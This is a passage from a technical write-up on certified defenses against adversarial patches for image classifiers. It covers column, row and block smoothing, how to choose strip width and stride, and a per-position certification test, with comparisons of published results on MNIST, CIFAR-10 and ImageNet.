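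An estimate of how often attacks happen can make the choice less arbitrary. If a share q of the images contains a patch, and the attacker always uses the worst possible one, the expected accuracy is at least

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × certified accuracy.

With the numbers above, width 4 is best if attackers put a patch on more than about 68% of the images. Width 6 is best between about 45% and 68%, and width 8 between about 21% and 45%. Below that, the widest strips are best. Few systems face attacks that often, but errors under attack may also do more harm. If one image in ten contains a patch, and an error on such an image is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, patched and clean images carry nearly equal total weight, and width 6 is best.

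### The MNIST peak

On MNIST, certified accuracy peaks at a strip width of 2 and then drops sharply. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for 5 by 5 patches with both vote rules.

| Width s | Required margin, out of 28 votes | Clean accuracy, θ = 0.3 | Certified accuracy, θ = 0.3 | Certified accuracy, top-1 voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 93.22% | 47.82% | 14.78% |
| 2 | 12 | 96.78% | 53.22% | 19.22% |
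| 3 | 14 | 97.70% | 47.22% | 19.48% |
| 4 | 16 | 97.92% | 32.98% | 19.86% |
| 5 | 18 | 98.26% | 25.72% | 21.50% |
| 6 | 20 | 98.30% | 21.52% | 22.20% |
| 7 | 22 | 98.60% | 15.94% | 20.34% |
| 8 | 24 | 98.68% | 11.52% | 18.90% |
| 9 | 26 | 98.82% | 8.16% | 17.28% |

Clean accuracy is already close to 97% at width 2, so wider strips can improve it only slightly. The black background also limits the benefit of wider strips. If a digit's ink spans n neighboring columns, n + s − 1 strips of width s contain some ink. Each extra pixel of width therefore adds one strip that can vote for the digit, but raises the required margin by two votes.

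The wide "3" in the earlier example, with ink in 15 columns and abstentions on the empty strips, was certified at width 2 despite a wrong vote. At width 5, 19 strips contain ink and certification requires a lead of 19 over a digit with a lower index, so all 19 must vote "3". At width 6, 20 strips contain ink but the required lead is 21, so certification is impossible. For narrower digits, it becomes impossible at smaller widths.

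Under top-1 voting, the best width is 6 instead of 2, because widening the strips also leaves fewer of them empty, and the votes from empty strips are mostly wrong. The same "3" has 12 empty strips at width 2 and 8 at width 6. On CIFAR-10, the best width is 4 with exact counting but 6 with sampling, because the majority condition is hardest to meet with narrow strips. A defender should therefore choose the counting method before the width.

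### Does the best width depend on the patch size?

Levine and Feizi repeated their column tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with other patch sizes, up to 9 by 9 on CIFAR-10. They report that the best width "seems not to depend on the patch size" and suggest that one trained network can defend against a broad range of patches.

It would be useful if the best strip width didn't depend on the patch size m, because a defender rarely knows how large the patch will be. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) calls it an obvious defect of smoothing methods that nobody can calculate their certified accuracy without a patch size. But the defender can collect the votes without knowing m, and could then use the same votes for every patch size. Some other defenses lack this flexibility. One is PatchGuard, a certified defense that masks suspicious features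 inside the network. In results listed by Salman and colleagues, PatchGuard set up for patches covering 1% of an ImageNet picture certifies 32.3% of images against those patches and none against patches covering 2%.

The formula for the required margin, 2(m + s − 1), seems to explain the finding. It adds the patch size m to the strip width s, so going from a 5 by 5 patch to a 9 by 9 patch raises the margin by eight votes at every width and leaves the difference in margin between any two widths unchanged.

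That isn't a proof, because the same rise in the required margin can make more images lose their certificates at one width than at another. The number lost depends on how many images have margins just above the old requirement. The following counts, for 100 images, are invented.

| Patch | Required margin, width 2 | Images certified, width 2 | Required margin, width 6 | Images certified, width 6 |
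|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 8 | 62 | 16 | 68 |
| 5 × 5 | 12 | 56 | 20 | 58 |
| 9 × 9 | 20 | 40 | 28 | 26 |

Width 6 always requires a margin eight votes higher than width 2, yet in this example it is better against small patches and worse against large ones. This is because many images have margins between 20 and 28 at width 6, while the margins at width 2 are more spread out.

Real results must also show this kind of reversal once patches are large enough. For any class other than the first, the ceiling on the margin limits the strip width s to ⌊(w − 1)/2⌋ − m + 1. On CIFAR-10, that limit is 11 for 5 by 5 patches, 7 for 9 by 9 patches and 3 for 13 by 13 patches, so strips of width 1 can still certify a nearly unanimous vote against 13 by 13 patches, but strips of width 4 cannot. The finding therefore concerns moderate patch sizes.

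Later results support it within that range. Chen and colleagues tested six networks on ImageNet at widths of 19, 25 and 37 pixels, against patches of 23, 32 and 39 pixels a side. For each network, the same width certified the most images at all three patch sizes. Salman and colleagues tested another six networks with the same widths and patches and found the same pattern, apart from one tie. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues compared only widths 2 and 4, and width 4 was better against both 2 by 2 and 4 by 4 patches.

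### Wider strips at test time on ImageNet

Levine and Feizi tried only one width on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues had faster networks, so they could test more widths. They trained six networks on strips 19 pixels wide, then classified and certified the test images with strips of 19, 25 and 37 pixels. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy against a 32 by 32 patch.

| Network | Width 19 | Width 25 | Width 37 |
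|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.6% / 19.8% | 52.7% / 20.0% | 54.3% / 18.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | 52.3% / 22.9% | 53.7% / 22.8% | 55.6% / 21.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% / 18.3% | 54.7% / 19.5% | 57.8% / 19.0% |
| ViT-Small | 63.5% / 31.6% | 65.1% / 31.9% | 67.1% / 30.7% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% / 28.1% | 64.2% / 29.1% | 67.2% / 28.8% |
| ViT-Base | 69.3% / 38.3% | 71.1% / 38.8% | 73.2% / 38.2% |

Widening the strip from 19 to 37 raises the required margin from 100 to 136 of the 224 votes. Clean accuracy rises by 3 to 6 points for every network, and certified accuracy changes by no more than about 1 point despite the larger margin. ViT-Base, for example, gains 3.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.1 points of certified accuracy.

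Salman and colleagues contrast this with the steep trade-off on CIFAR-10, which they also observed. A network they trained on strips of width 5 had its highest certified accuracy at a test width of 4, and that accuracy dropped quickly at larger widths.

Part of the contrast disappears when both datasets are put on the same scale. The required margin as a share of all votes is 2(m + s − 1)/w, so it depends on the widths of the strip and the patch relative to the image. The usual patches have similar relative widths, 16% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on ImageNet. Strip widths of 19, 25 and 37 on ImageNet require margins of 45%, 50% and 61% of the votes, and widths of 3, 4 and 6 on CIFAR-10 require 44%, 50% and 63%. Over those three CIFAR-10 widths, Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy went from 56.8% to 58.1% to 56.3%, which is nearly as flat as the ImageNet results, while clean accuracy rose by 6 points.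 The steep part of the CIFAR-10 table, from width 8 to width 11, corresponds to strips 56 to 77 pixels wide on ImageNet, far wider than the 37 pixels in the table above.

### Training width and test width

The training width is the width of the strips the network learns from, and the test width is the width of the strips whose classifications are counted as votes. The two widths can differ. Only the test width appears in the theorem, but the training width affects how accurate the votes are.

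Salman and colleagues also trained and tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-Small with the same strip width in training and testing, for widths from 1 to 67 pixels. Together with the table above, these results separate the effect of the training width from that of the test width. The numbers are certified accuracies against 32 by 32 patches.

| Network | Trained at 19, tested at 19 | Trained at 19, tested at 37 | Trained and tested at its best width |
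|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.3% | 19.0% | 27% (width 37) |
| ViT-Small | 31.6% | 30.7% | about 33% |

Testing the ResNet-50 at width 37 adds less than 1 point if it was trained only on narrower strips, and training it at width 37 as well adds another 8 points. The ViT-Small gains only 1.3 points over width 19, even at its best training width. Salman and colleagues conclude that vision transformers can be trained on narrow strips, which is faster, and certified with wider ones. A convolutional network needs to be trained at the width it will use.

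The ViT-Small leads the other network by 13 points at width 19, but by only 6 points when each network uses its own best width. Width 19 suits the transformer much better, so comparing the networks only at that width exaggerates the transformer's advantage.

Chen and colleagues got a different answer for the ResNet-50. They apparently trained each network at the width they tested. Their certified accuracies against 32 by 32 patches were as follows.

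| Network | Width 19 | Width 25 | Width 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.5% | 24.7% | 21.9% |
| ViT-Small | 27.8% | 28.6% | 28.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 35.0% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| ViT-Base | 28.7% | 31.1% | 31.9% |
| ViT-Base with reconstruction training | 40.7% | 40.8% | 41.7% |

Here the ResNet-50 is best at width 25 and loses nearly 3 points at width 37, where Salman and colleagues found its peak. Both groups used the same kind of network and the same patch, so the training recipe or the vote rule must explain the difference. Chen and colleagues trained for 120 passes instead of 30 and used a threshold of 0.2, whereas Salman and colleagues used early stopping and top-1 voting. A low threshold hurt wide columns on CIFAR-10, so it may have done the same here. Neither group varied these choices one at a time, so the cause is uncertain. The best width for one recipe may therefore not be the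 best for another.

The three largest networks in this table do best at width 37, the widest that Chen and colleagues tried, so they may do even better with wider strips. For the ViT-Base with reconstruction training, widening the strip from 19 to 37 also raised clean accuracy from 73.5% to 78.6%.

Even so, width 19 has remained a common choice. It corresponds to the width of 25 that Levine and Feizi used on larger images without comparing it with other widths. Zhou and colleagues still used 19 in 2025, following Salman and colleagues. For ViT-Base, the results above suggest that using width 19 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points without improving certified accuracy.

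Speed is the best argument for narrow strips. A vision transformer that skips blank squares takes longer on wider strips, because fewer squares are blank. Salman and colleagues' ViT-Base needed 31.5 seconds for 1,024 images at widths 19 and 25, and 58.7 seconds at width 37. Width 25 is a good compromise for this network because it is just as fast as width 19 and has slightly higher standard and certified accuracy. A ResNet also processes the blank area, so its running time doesn't depend on the strip width.

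### A procedure for the search

Testing a new width is cheap and training at a new width is expensive, so it makes sense to vary the test width first.

1. Set aside images for tuning and list the patch sizes that matter. Find the widest strip that could certify anything against the largest of these patches, using the limit ⌊(w − 1)/2⌋ − m + 1. For a 32 by 32 patch on a 224-pixel image, that is 80 pixels.
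2. Train one network on strips about 10% to 12% as wide as the image. That means 3 or 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and about 25 on ImageNet.
3. Run this network on the tuning images at several test widths, from about half the training width to twice that width, and store the scores for every strip. With Salman and colleagues' ViT-Base, running 5,000 images at widths of 19, 25 and 37 would take about ten minutes on one graphics processor.
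4. Recount the stored scores for each vote rule and threshold, and record clean accuracy and the certified accuracy for every patch size on the list.
5. Train a second network at a wider setting, such as one and a half times the first width, and repeat steps 3 and 4. This step matters most for convolutional networks. If the second network is clearly better, train a third at a still wider setting. If it is worse, try a narrower one.
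6. Continue until the best width has worse widths on both sides of it. If the best result is at the end of the tested range, the range was too short.
7. Drop every setting that another one beats on both clean and certified accuracy, and choose among the rest according to how much each kind of accuracy is worth. Retrain before trusting a difference of a point or less.
8. Measure the chosen setting once on images that played no part in the search.

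On small images, a defender can skip the shortcuts and train a network at every width. A CIFAR-10 network takes 2.5 hours to train on one graphics processor, so covering all 11 possible widths takes a little over a day. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues' largest network took about two days to train at a single width, so starting with test widths saves a lot of time.

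## Choosing between columns, rows and blocks

The same proof covers columns, full-width rows and squares, so the search for a good width works the same way for all three. Columns are the usual choice. In the tests that compared the shapes, the best columns certified more images against square patches than the best rows or squares, and columns need far fewer runs of the network than squares do. Their main weakness is against wide, flat patches.

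### Accuracy on the three datasets

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 58.08% of images against 5 by 5 patches with their best columns (width 4) and 56.08% with their best squares (width 12). In both settings, a patch can overlap exactly a quarter of the possible columns or squares. The squares certified fewer images even though they keep slightly more pixels (144 against 128) and reached higher clean accuracy (86.4% against 84.0%).

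The best column result used a vote threshold, and the best square result used top-1 voting. The next table uses top-1 voting for both and pairs columns with squares of similar clean accuracy.

| Column width | Hit fraction | Clean | Certified | Square width | Hit fraction | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.0% | 83.7% | 57.4% | 11 | 22.0% | 84.4% | 55.2% |
| 5 | 28.1% | 85.3% | 56.0% | 12 | 25.0% | 86.4% | 56.1% |
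| 6 | 31.3% | 87.6% | 55.7% | 13 | 28.2% | 88.3% | 54.7% |
| 7 | 34.4% | 89.1% | 54.1% | 14 | 31.6% | 89.9% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 90.3% | 53.0% | 15 | 35.3% | 90.9% | 53.4% |
| 10 | 43.8% | 91.6% | 49.6% | 16 | 39.1% | 91.8% | 50.1% |

Columns have a clear lead only at width 4. In the last three rows of the table, squares lead on both measures by less than a percentage point, which could easily be chance with 5,000 images. A user who wants clean accuracy near 90% on CIFAR-10 can expect about the same certified accuracy from either shape, so they should choose the one that takes less computation.

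On MNIST the gap is much larger. Certified accuracy was 53.22% with the best columns, 45.32% with the best rows and 44.04% with the best squares. The columns and rows were both 2 pixels wide, so they had the same number of pixels and hit fraction and differed only in orientation. Rows did better than columns at larger widths, though, as these certified accuracies with θ = 0.3 show.

| Strip width | Columns | Rows |
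|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.2% | 45.3% |
| 3 | 47.2% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 33.0% | 42.0% |
| 6 | 21.5% | 37.0% |
| 9 | 8.2% | 23.8% |

The shape of the digits probably explains both results. Most digits are taller than they are wide, so more rows than columns contain ink. Suppose the ink spans 20 rows and 15 columns. At width 6, it reaches 25 row strips but only 20 column strips, and a certificate requires a lead of at least 20 votes. As strips widen, columns therefore have too few votes for a certificate before rows do. At width 2, both kinds have enough inked strips, and the quality of each vote matters more. A thin vertical slice through a "3" crosses three strokes, but a horizontal one often crosses only one, which could equally belong to a "7" or a "9".

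This reasoning is specific to digits. Levine and Feizi tested rows only on MNIST, and Salman and colleagues report only columns and squares, so there is little evidence on how rows perform on photographs. Columns may do better there, because a photograph often has sky at the top and ground at the bottom, and a column includes part of both and of whatever is between them. But on square images a row classifier takes the same compute to train and run as a column classifier, so it is worth training one before settling on columns.

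On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues tried squares 55 to 115 pixels wide, classifying only every 7th, 10th or 14th position, and then tested one of the best widths, 75, at every spacing from 1 to 20 pixels. With ViT-Base, the best squares certified up to 5 percentage points fewer images than columns, and classifying all 50,176 positions didn't close the gap. The margin requirement can't explain the gap, because against a 32 by 32 patch a square of width 75 needs a lead of 44.8% of the votes and a column of width 19 needs 44.6%. The square also keeps about a third more pixels (5,625 against 4,256).

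### Why columns certify more

Squares are usually touched less often than columns with the same number of pixels. Take a square image w pixels wide and an ablation that keeps k pixels. The hit fraction is

(w(m − 1) + k) / w² for a column, and

((m − 1)² + 2(m − 1)√k + k) / w² for a square.

When the two hit fractions are compared, k cancels, and dividing by m − 1 shows that the square has the lower hit fraction if its side, √k, is shorter than (w − m + 1)/2. For the usual patches, that limit is 12 pixels on MNIST, 14 on CIFAR-10 and 96 on ImageNet. The best squares were 8, 12 and about 75 pixels wide, all below the limit, so the columns' lead must come from better votes.

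Levine and Feizi's MNIST base classifier was more accurate on columns, and they speculated that a column shows the classifier more varied parts of the image. When they tested several squares at once, adding a second square helped, which gives the idea some support. But nobody has tested it directly on photographs.

Two other explanations are also untested. Photographers tend to place the subject near the middle. Every column spans the picture's full height and so includes part of its middle rows, while a square in a corner may contain only background. Such squares would spread votes over wrong classes. The correct class could still come first, which would fit the squares' high clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its margin would be smaller.

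The other possible explanation is the wrap-around at the image edges. At the settings compared here, more than half of the squares combine pieces from opposite sides of the image, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but fewer than a tenth of the columns do. The base classifier may be less accurate on these wrapped squares. A defender can check both explanations without training anything, by sorting the stored votes by position and comparing the accuracy of corner, central and wrapped squares.

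### Running cost

Column smoothing runs the network once per pixel of image width, while smoothing with square blocks runs it once per pixel of the image. For a 224 by 224 photograph, that is 224 runs against 50,176. Training takes about the same amount of computation for either shape, because each training step uses one ablation per image. Classifying an image takes far more computation with blocks, even for a user who doesn't need certificates, because the smoothed classifier has to collect all the votes to give an answer.

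| Dataset | Runs, columns | Runs, squares | GPU-seconds per image, columns | GPU-seconds per image, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 784 | 0.0013 | 0.0096 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.006 | 0.170 |
| ImageNet, 299 pixels wide | 299 | 89,401 | 2.49 | not measured |

These timings are from Levine and Feizi, who used the best setting for each shape. On CIFAR-10, squares took 28 times as long as columns, close to the 32 times expected from the number of runs. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) reports the same ratio. Certifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took 28 seconds with columns and 788 seconds with squares. On MNIST the ratio is only about 7, probably because the network is so small that fixed overhead such as loading data takes up much of the time.

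Even column smoothing is slow on ImageNet. In Salman and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 1,024 photographs in 0.67 seconds, while the column-smoothed version took 149.5 seconds, or 223 times as long. Squares would take 224 times as long as columns, or about nine hours for the same photographs. Vision transformers can skip the blank regions, which cut the time for columns to 14.0 seconds with ViT-Small.

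### Skipping positions

Strips that start one pixel apart are almost identical, so the network usually classifies both the same way. A defender can therefore classify only the strips that start at pixel columns 0, t, 2t and so on, where t is the stride. This reduces the number of network runs by a factor of about t. With squares, the stride applies both across and down, so the number of runs falls by a factor of about t².

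The hit count changes as well. A patch of width m touches the strips that start at m + s − 1 consecutive positions. Among that many consecutive whole numbers, at most ⌈(m + s − 1)/t⌉ are multiples of t, so

Δ for columns = ⌈(m + s − 1)/t⌉, and

Δ for blocks = ⌈(m + s − 1)/t⌉².

The certificate still requires a margin of 2Δ, but there are fewer votes in total. With t = 1, the hit counts are those in the theorems. With t = s, the strips lie side by side and the column formula becomes ⌈(m − 1)/s⌉ + 1, the count Levine and Feizi used for columns on a grid.

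In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) derived the same expression for a network in which each internal feature depends on a small region of the image. They calculated that the widest patch that can touch only n regions is nt − s + 1 pixels wide, then solved for n.

Salman and colleagues' appendix gives a different formula, which in the notation used here is ⌈(m + t − 1)/t⌉ and omits the strip width. That can't be right, because at t = 1 it gives m, while the same paper gives m + s − 1 for columns without a stride. Their results for ViT-Base with strips of width 19 and a stride of 10 show which formula they actually used.

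| Patch | Δ with the strip width | Δ as printed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 × 23 (1% of the image) | 5 | 4 | 36.9% |
| 32 × 32 (2%) | 5 | 5 | 36.9% |
| 39 × 39 (3%) | 6 | 5 | 31.4% |

Patch size affects certified accuracy only through the hit count. Certified accuracy is the same for the 1% and 2% patches and lower for the 3% patch, which fits only the formula that includes the strip width. The other five networks in the tables follow the same pattern at this setting. The mistake is therefore in the printed formula and not in the results, but a program that used this formula would issue false certificates. For a 23 by 23 patch, it would accept a margin of 9 votes, although the patch can touch five strips and so reduce the margin by 10.

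### How much accuracy a stride costs

A stride of 10 cut ViT-Base's time for 1,024 photographs from 31.5 seconds to 3.15, and lowered its clean accuracy only from 69.3% to 68.3%. The loss of certified accuracy depends on the combination of stride and strip width, as Salman and colleagues' results for ViT-Base against 32 by 32 patches show.

| Strip width | Stride 1 | Stride 5 | Stride 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
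| 19 | 38.3% | 37.7% | 36.9% |
| 25 | 38.8% | 36.0% | 35.2% |
| 37 | 38.2% | 36.4% | 36.1% |

Of the three widths, 25 performs best without a stride and worst with one. Salman and colleagues also report that certified accuracy can fall and then rise again as the stride grows.

Rounding in the hit count probably explains most of this. At width 19, a 32-pixel patch touches 50 consecutive positions, which both 5 and 10 divide exactly. At width 25, it touches 56. Dividing 56 by 5 gives 11.2, so the defender has to allow for 12 strips, almost one more than the patch touches on average.

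A defender can avoid this loss by choosing the stride and the width together. The best stride divides both the image width and m + s − 1. The next table gives the required margin as a share of all votes for a 32 by 32 patch on an image 224 pixels wide.

| Stride | Number of strips | Required margin, width 19 | Required margin, width 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 44.6% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 56 | 46.4% | 50.0% |
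| 7 | 32 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 28 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 14 | 16 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 14 | 57.1% | 57.1% |

At width 25, a stride of 14 requires the same share of the votes as classifying every position, but takes 16 runs instead of 224. At strides of 7, 8 and 14, width 19 requires as large a margin as width 25, so the narrower strip doesn't make certification easier. A defender who cares about several patch sizes should repeat this calculation for each, because a stride that suits one may waste votes on another.

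Strides matter more for squares, which are too slow on ImageNet without them. Salman and colleagues found that squares of width 75 certified about as many images with a stride of 18 as with a stride of 1. They say the larger stride makes certification 18 times faster, but a stride of 18 in both directions leaves 13 × 13 = 169 squares out of 50,176, which is nearly 300 times fewer. They also seem to understate how slow squares are when they report that ViT-Small with squares of width 75 and a stride of 10 is only 2.8 times slower than an ordinary ResNet-50. Their timings give that ratio for about 23 runs per image, but a stride of 10 in both directions needs 23 × 23 = 529 runs, which would make it about 65 times slower. Squares are therefore feasible with a stride, but they still need far more computation than columns with the same stride.

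### Strides that don't divide the image width

The formula for Δ assumes evenly spaced starting positions all the way around the image. If strips wrap around the edge, this is true only when t divides w. On an image 224 pixels wide, a stride of 10 gives starting positions 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 220, but the gap from 220 back around to 0 is only four pixels.

A 32 by 32 patch at the left edge covers pixel columns 0 to 31. With strips of width 19, the strips that start at 0, 10, 20 and 30 touch it. The strip that starts at 210 wraps around to cover columns 0 to 4, so it touches the patch too, as does the strip that starts at 220. The patch touches six strips, but the formula gives five. The same happens when the patch starts anywhere from column 0 to 4 or from 9 to 14. The correct hit count is therefore six, and an image needs a margin of more than 12 of the 23 votes instead of more than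 10.

This could affect published results. Salman and colleagues define their columns as wrapping around the image. They report identical figures for 1% and 2% patches, so they must have used the same hit count for both, but with wrapped strips the correct counts would be five and six. If their program wraps the strips in the strided tests, the certified accuracy of ViT-Base against 2% patches should be 31.4%, the value for a hit count of six, instead of the published 36.9%. If it leaves out the strips that cross the edge, or cuts them off there, the published figure is correct. The paper doesn't specify which method was used, so the answer depends on the released code.

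A defender can avoid the problem by choosing a stride that divides the image width, such as 7, 8, 14 or 16 for 224 pixels. Counting the hits directly instead of relying on a formula is even safer.

```
function HIT_COUNT(image width w, strip width s, patch width m, list of starts):
    D = 0
    for a = 0 to w - m:                # every position of the patch
        hits = 0
        for each i in starts:
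            if any of i, i+1, ..., i+s-1 (each modulo w)
               lies between a and a+m-1:
                hits = hits + 1
        D = larger of D and hits
    return D
```

The list of starts has to be the one the classifier uses, and the "modulo w" has to match how the program treats the edge. For an ImageNet photograph with a stride of 10, the function checks 193 patch positions and 23 strips, which takes a fraction of a second and is needed only once per setting. For squares, the defender runs the function once horizontally and once vertically and multiplies the results.

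### Patches that aren't square

All the results so far are for square patches. For a rectangle m_w pixels wide and m_h pixels high, the same overlap argument gives

Δ for columns = m_w + s − 1,

Δ for rows = m_h + s − 1,

Δ for blocks = (m_w + s − 1)(m_h + s − 1).

Neither factor can be larger than the number of positions in its direction. As the proof for columns shows, a column certificate depends only on the patch's width, so it covers patches of any height. Likewise, a row certificate covers patches of any width.

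The same 24 pixels can therefore be harmless or very damaging to a column classifier, depending on how the attacker arranges them. The table gives the margin a certificate requires on CIFAR-10, as a share of all votes, for columns and rows of width 4 and squares of width 12.

| Patch, width × height | Columns | Rows | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | impossible | 25% | 75% |
| 12 × 2 | 94% | 31% | 58% |
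| 6 × 4 | 56% | 44% | 50% |
| 4 × 6 | 44% | 56% | 50% |
| 2 × 12 | 31% | 94% | 58% |
| 1 × 24 | 25% | impossible | 75% |

A patch 2 pixels wide and 12 high touches five columns, so a lead of 10 of the 32 votes is enough. If the patch is turned on its side, it touches 15 columns and requires a lead of 30. A patch 24 pixels wide touches 27 columns, more than half of them, so no margin is large enough. Square blocks require the same margin for either orientation. They do best against compact patches, because the number of blocks a patch touches, (m_w + s − 1)(m_h + s − 1), is smallest for a given patch area when the patch is square.

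Metzen and Yatsura tested column smoothing on CIFAR-10 against 24-pixel patches of different proportions. Its certified accuracy fell close to 0% against patches of 24 × 1 and 12 × 2. Their own defense, a convolutional network whose votes each depend on a small square region, certified at least 40% of images whatever the proportions of the patch. They argue that an attacker has no reason to prefer square patches, so they don't consider column smoothing a general defense against patches.

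Their argument is right if the attacker is limited by the patch's area. It is weaker if the attacker is limited by the patch's width, for example because a sticker has to fit on a narrow pole. Certified accuracy against 5 by 5 patches does not show how well a column classifier handles a wide, short patch of the same area, and published results for columns rarely include a figure for such patches.

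Results from PatchGuard also suggest that patch shape has fairly little effect on defenses based on small square regions. Xiang and colleagues applied their formula to each direction separately and tested nine rectangular patches of 2,112 to 2,304 pixels on ImageNet, from 16 by 144 to 144 by 16. Certified accuracy ranged from 11.7% to 15.3%, and was 14.2% for the 48 by 48 square. With columns of width 19, however, certifying against a patch 16 pixels wide and 144 high would require a lead of 30% of the votes, and certifying against the same patch on its side would be impossible.

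If the likely patches are flat, such as a strip of tape across a sign, a defender can use rows. If the orientation is unknown, squares are the safe choice, but they need 32 times as many runs on CIFAR-10. A defender can also pool the votes of all columns and all rows, which takes fewer runs than squares. The proof still holds, because it needs only the number of votes a patch can touch, which is the sum of the counts for columns and rows. On CIFAR-10, strips of width 4 give 64 votes. A 5 × 5 patch touches 16 of them, so the required margin is still half of the votes. A 12 × 2 patch touches 20 in either orientation and requires a margin of 63%, close to the 58% for squares, with 64 runs instead of 1,024. Very long patches remain a problem, since a 24 × 1 patch would require 97%. None of the experiments described here tried this mixture, so it isn't known how accurately one network would vote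 on both kinds of strip.

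## Certifying more images from the same votes

The basic column theorem is sound, but it fails to certify some images whose predictions no patch could change, because it assumes that every strip the patch touches voted for the winning class. A defender who stores each strip's vote, not just the totals, can check this assumption without running the network again.

Xiang and colleagues illustrate the waste with eleven votes in a row, where C is a vote for the correct class and W a vote for a wrong one:

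C C W C C W C C W C C

Suppose a patch can touch any three neighboring votes, and class C leads class W by 8 votes to 3. The basic rule requires a margin of 2 × 3 = 6, so this image, with a margin of 5, gets no certificate. But if the votes are arranged so that every three neighbors include exactly one W, the attacker can flip only two C votes. The worst attack then leaves 6 votes for C and 5 for W, so the prediction is still C.

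This works only because the row has two ends. If the votes came from strips that wrap around the image, the last two votes and the first one would also be neighbors. All three are C, so a patch at the edge of the image could flip them all to W, leaving 5 votes for C and 6 for W. A sharper test for wrapped strips therefore has to treat the votes as a ring.

### Checking every patch position

The sharper test goes through every position the patch could take. At each one, it removes the votes the patch touches, gives them all to the strongest rival class, and checks that the leading class still wins.

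```
function CERTIFY_BY_POSITION(vote of every strip, patch width m):
    c = class with the most votes; on a tie, the lowest index
    for a = 0 to w - m:                  # every position of the patch
        T = all strips that overlap pixel columns a to a+m-1
        for every class r:
            left[r] = number of votes for r on strips outside T
        for every other class r:
            extra = 1 if r < c, otherwise 0
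            if left[c] < left[r] + size(T) + extra:
                return c, "no certificate"
    return c, "certificate"
```

Metzen and Yatsura proved a general version of this test for votes added up over regions of an image, and showed that Levine and Feizi's rule is a weaker form of it. To prove it for strips, let x′ be any image that differs from x only inside a patch at position a. The strips outside T are identical in both images, so they cast the same votes. On x′, the leader c has at least left[c] votes, and a rival r has at most left[r] votes plus one for each strip in T. If the check succeeds, c has more votes than r, or ties with r and wins the tie. Since the loop covers every position and every rival, the answer for x′ is c.

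Every image that passes the basic rule also passes this test. The strips in T can account for at most size(T) votes of the leader's margin, so a margin of 2Δ leaves at least Δ outside T, as the test requires. For ordinary voting, no test that uses only the votes can certify more images, because if this test fails for some position and rival, an attacker who controlled all the touched votes could change the answer.

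The extra computation is small. When the patch moves by one pixel, one strip usually enters T and one leaves it, so the program only has to update the counts. A 32 by 32 patch on an ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide has 193 horizontal positions. With 1,000 classes, that makes about 193,000 comparisons, which is negligible next to 224 runs of the network. For square blocks, Metzen and Yatsura use a summed-area table, in which each entry holds the sum of all votes above and to the left of it, so any rectangle's total takes four lookups. They saw no noticeable increase in certification time.

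The test also handles strides without a formula for Δ, because it lists the strips that each patch position touches. A defender can rerun it with increasing m to find the largest patch an image can withstand.

### An image that the basic rule leaves out

For example, with strips of width 4 and a 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image, Δ = 8. The votes below are invented.

| Strips | Votes in order |
|---|---|
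| 0–7 | dog, dog, dog, dog, dog, dog, cat, cat |
| 8–15 | dog, dog, horse, dog, dog, dog, cat, cat |
| 16–23 | dog, dog, dog, dog, dog, dog, cat, cat |
| 24–31 | dog, dog, dog, dog, horse, horse, cat, cat |

Dog has 21 votes, cat 8 and horse 3. The margin is 13, but the basic rule requires 17 because cat has a lower index than dog. The basic rule would certify this image only against patches up to 3 by 3. The next table applies the position test at four of the 28 patch positions.

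| Patch covers columns | Strips touched | Votes left for dog | Votes left for cat | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 29–31 and 0–4 | 16 | 6 | dog 16, cat 14 |
| 3–7 | 0–7 | 15 | 6 | dog 15, cat 14 |
| 11–15 | 8–15 | 16 | 6 | dog 16, cat 14 |
| 27–31 | 24–31 | 17 | 6 | dog 17, cat 14 |

Any eight neighboring strips contain exactly two cat votes and so at most six dog votes. Dog therefore wins by at least 15 to 14 wherever the patch is, and the image is certified.

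The order of the votes matters. If the eight cat votes were all next to each other, a patch elsewhere could touch eight strips that all voted for dog. Dog could then fall to 13 votes and cat could rise to 16, so the test would rightly give no certificate, even though the original totals are the same.

### When the positions help

If even one patch position touches only strips that voted for the winner, the position test requires the same margin as the basic rule. It can therefore certify an image that the basic rule does not only if every patch position touches at least one strip that voted differently.

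The test also requires a minimum margin. With Δ = 8, patches at columns 0, 8, 16 and 24 together touch each of the 32 strips once, so at least one of them touches strips that supply at least a quarter of the winner's lead. The winner must therefore lead by at least 12 votes over a rival with a lower index and by at least 11 over one with a higher index, compared with 17 and 16 under the basic rule. So the test can help only images with margins from 11 to 16.

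Metzen and Yatsura measured the gain on BagCert, their network in which each vote depends on a small square region. With the same trained models, replacing the basic rule with the position test raised certified accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy stayed the same because the test doesn't affect the vote. The gain is probably smaller for column models, because neighboring strips usually get the same vote, which likely makes long runs of winning votes common.

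A failed check doesn't prove that an attack exists, because a patch may not control every vote it touches. Metzen and Yatsura attacked their own models by placing a patch where the position test left the smallest lead and optimizing its pixels in 100 steps. The patch usually flipped votes near the middle of the touched region, but votes near the region's edge seemed much harder to flip. To use this difference, a certificate would need information about the network itself.

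### Masking the most suspicious votes

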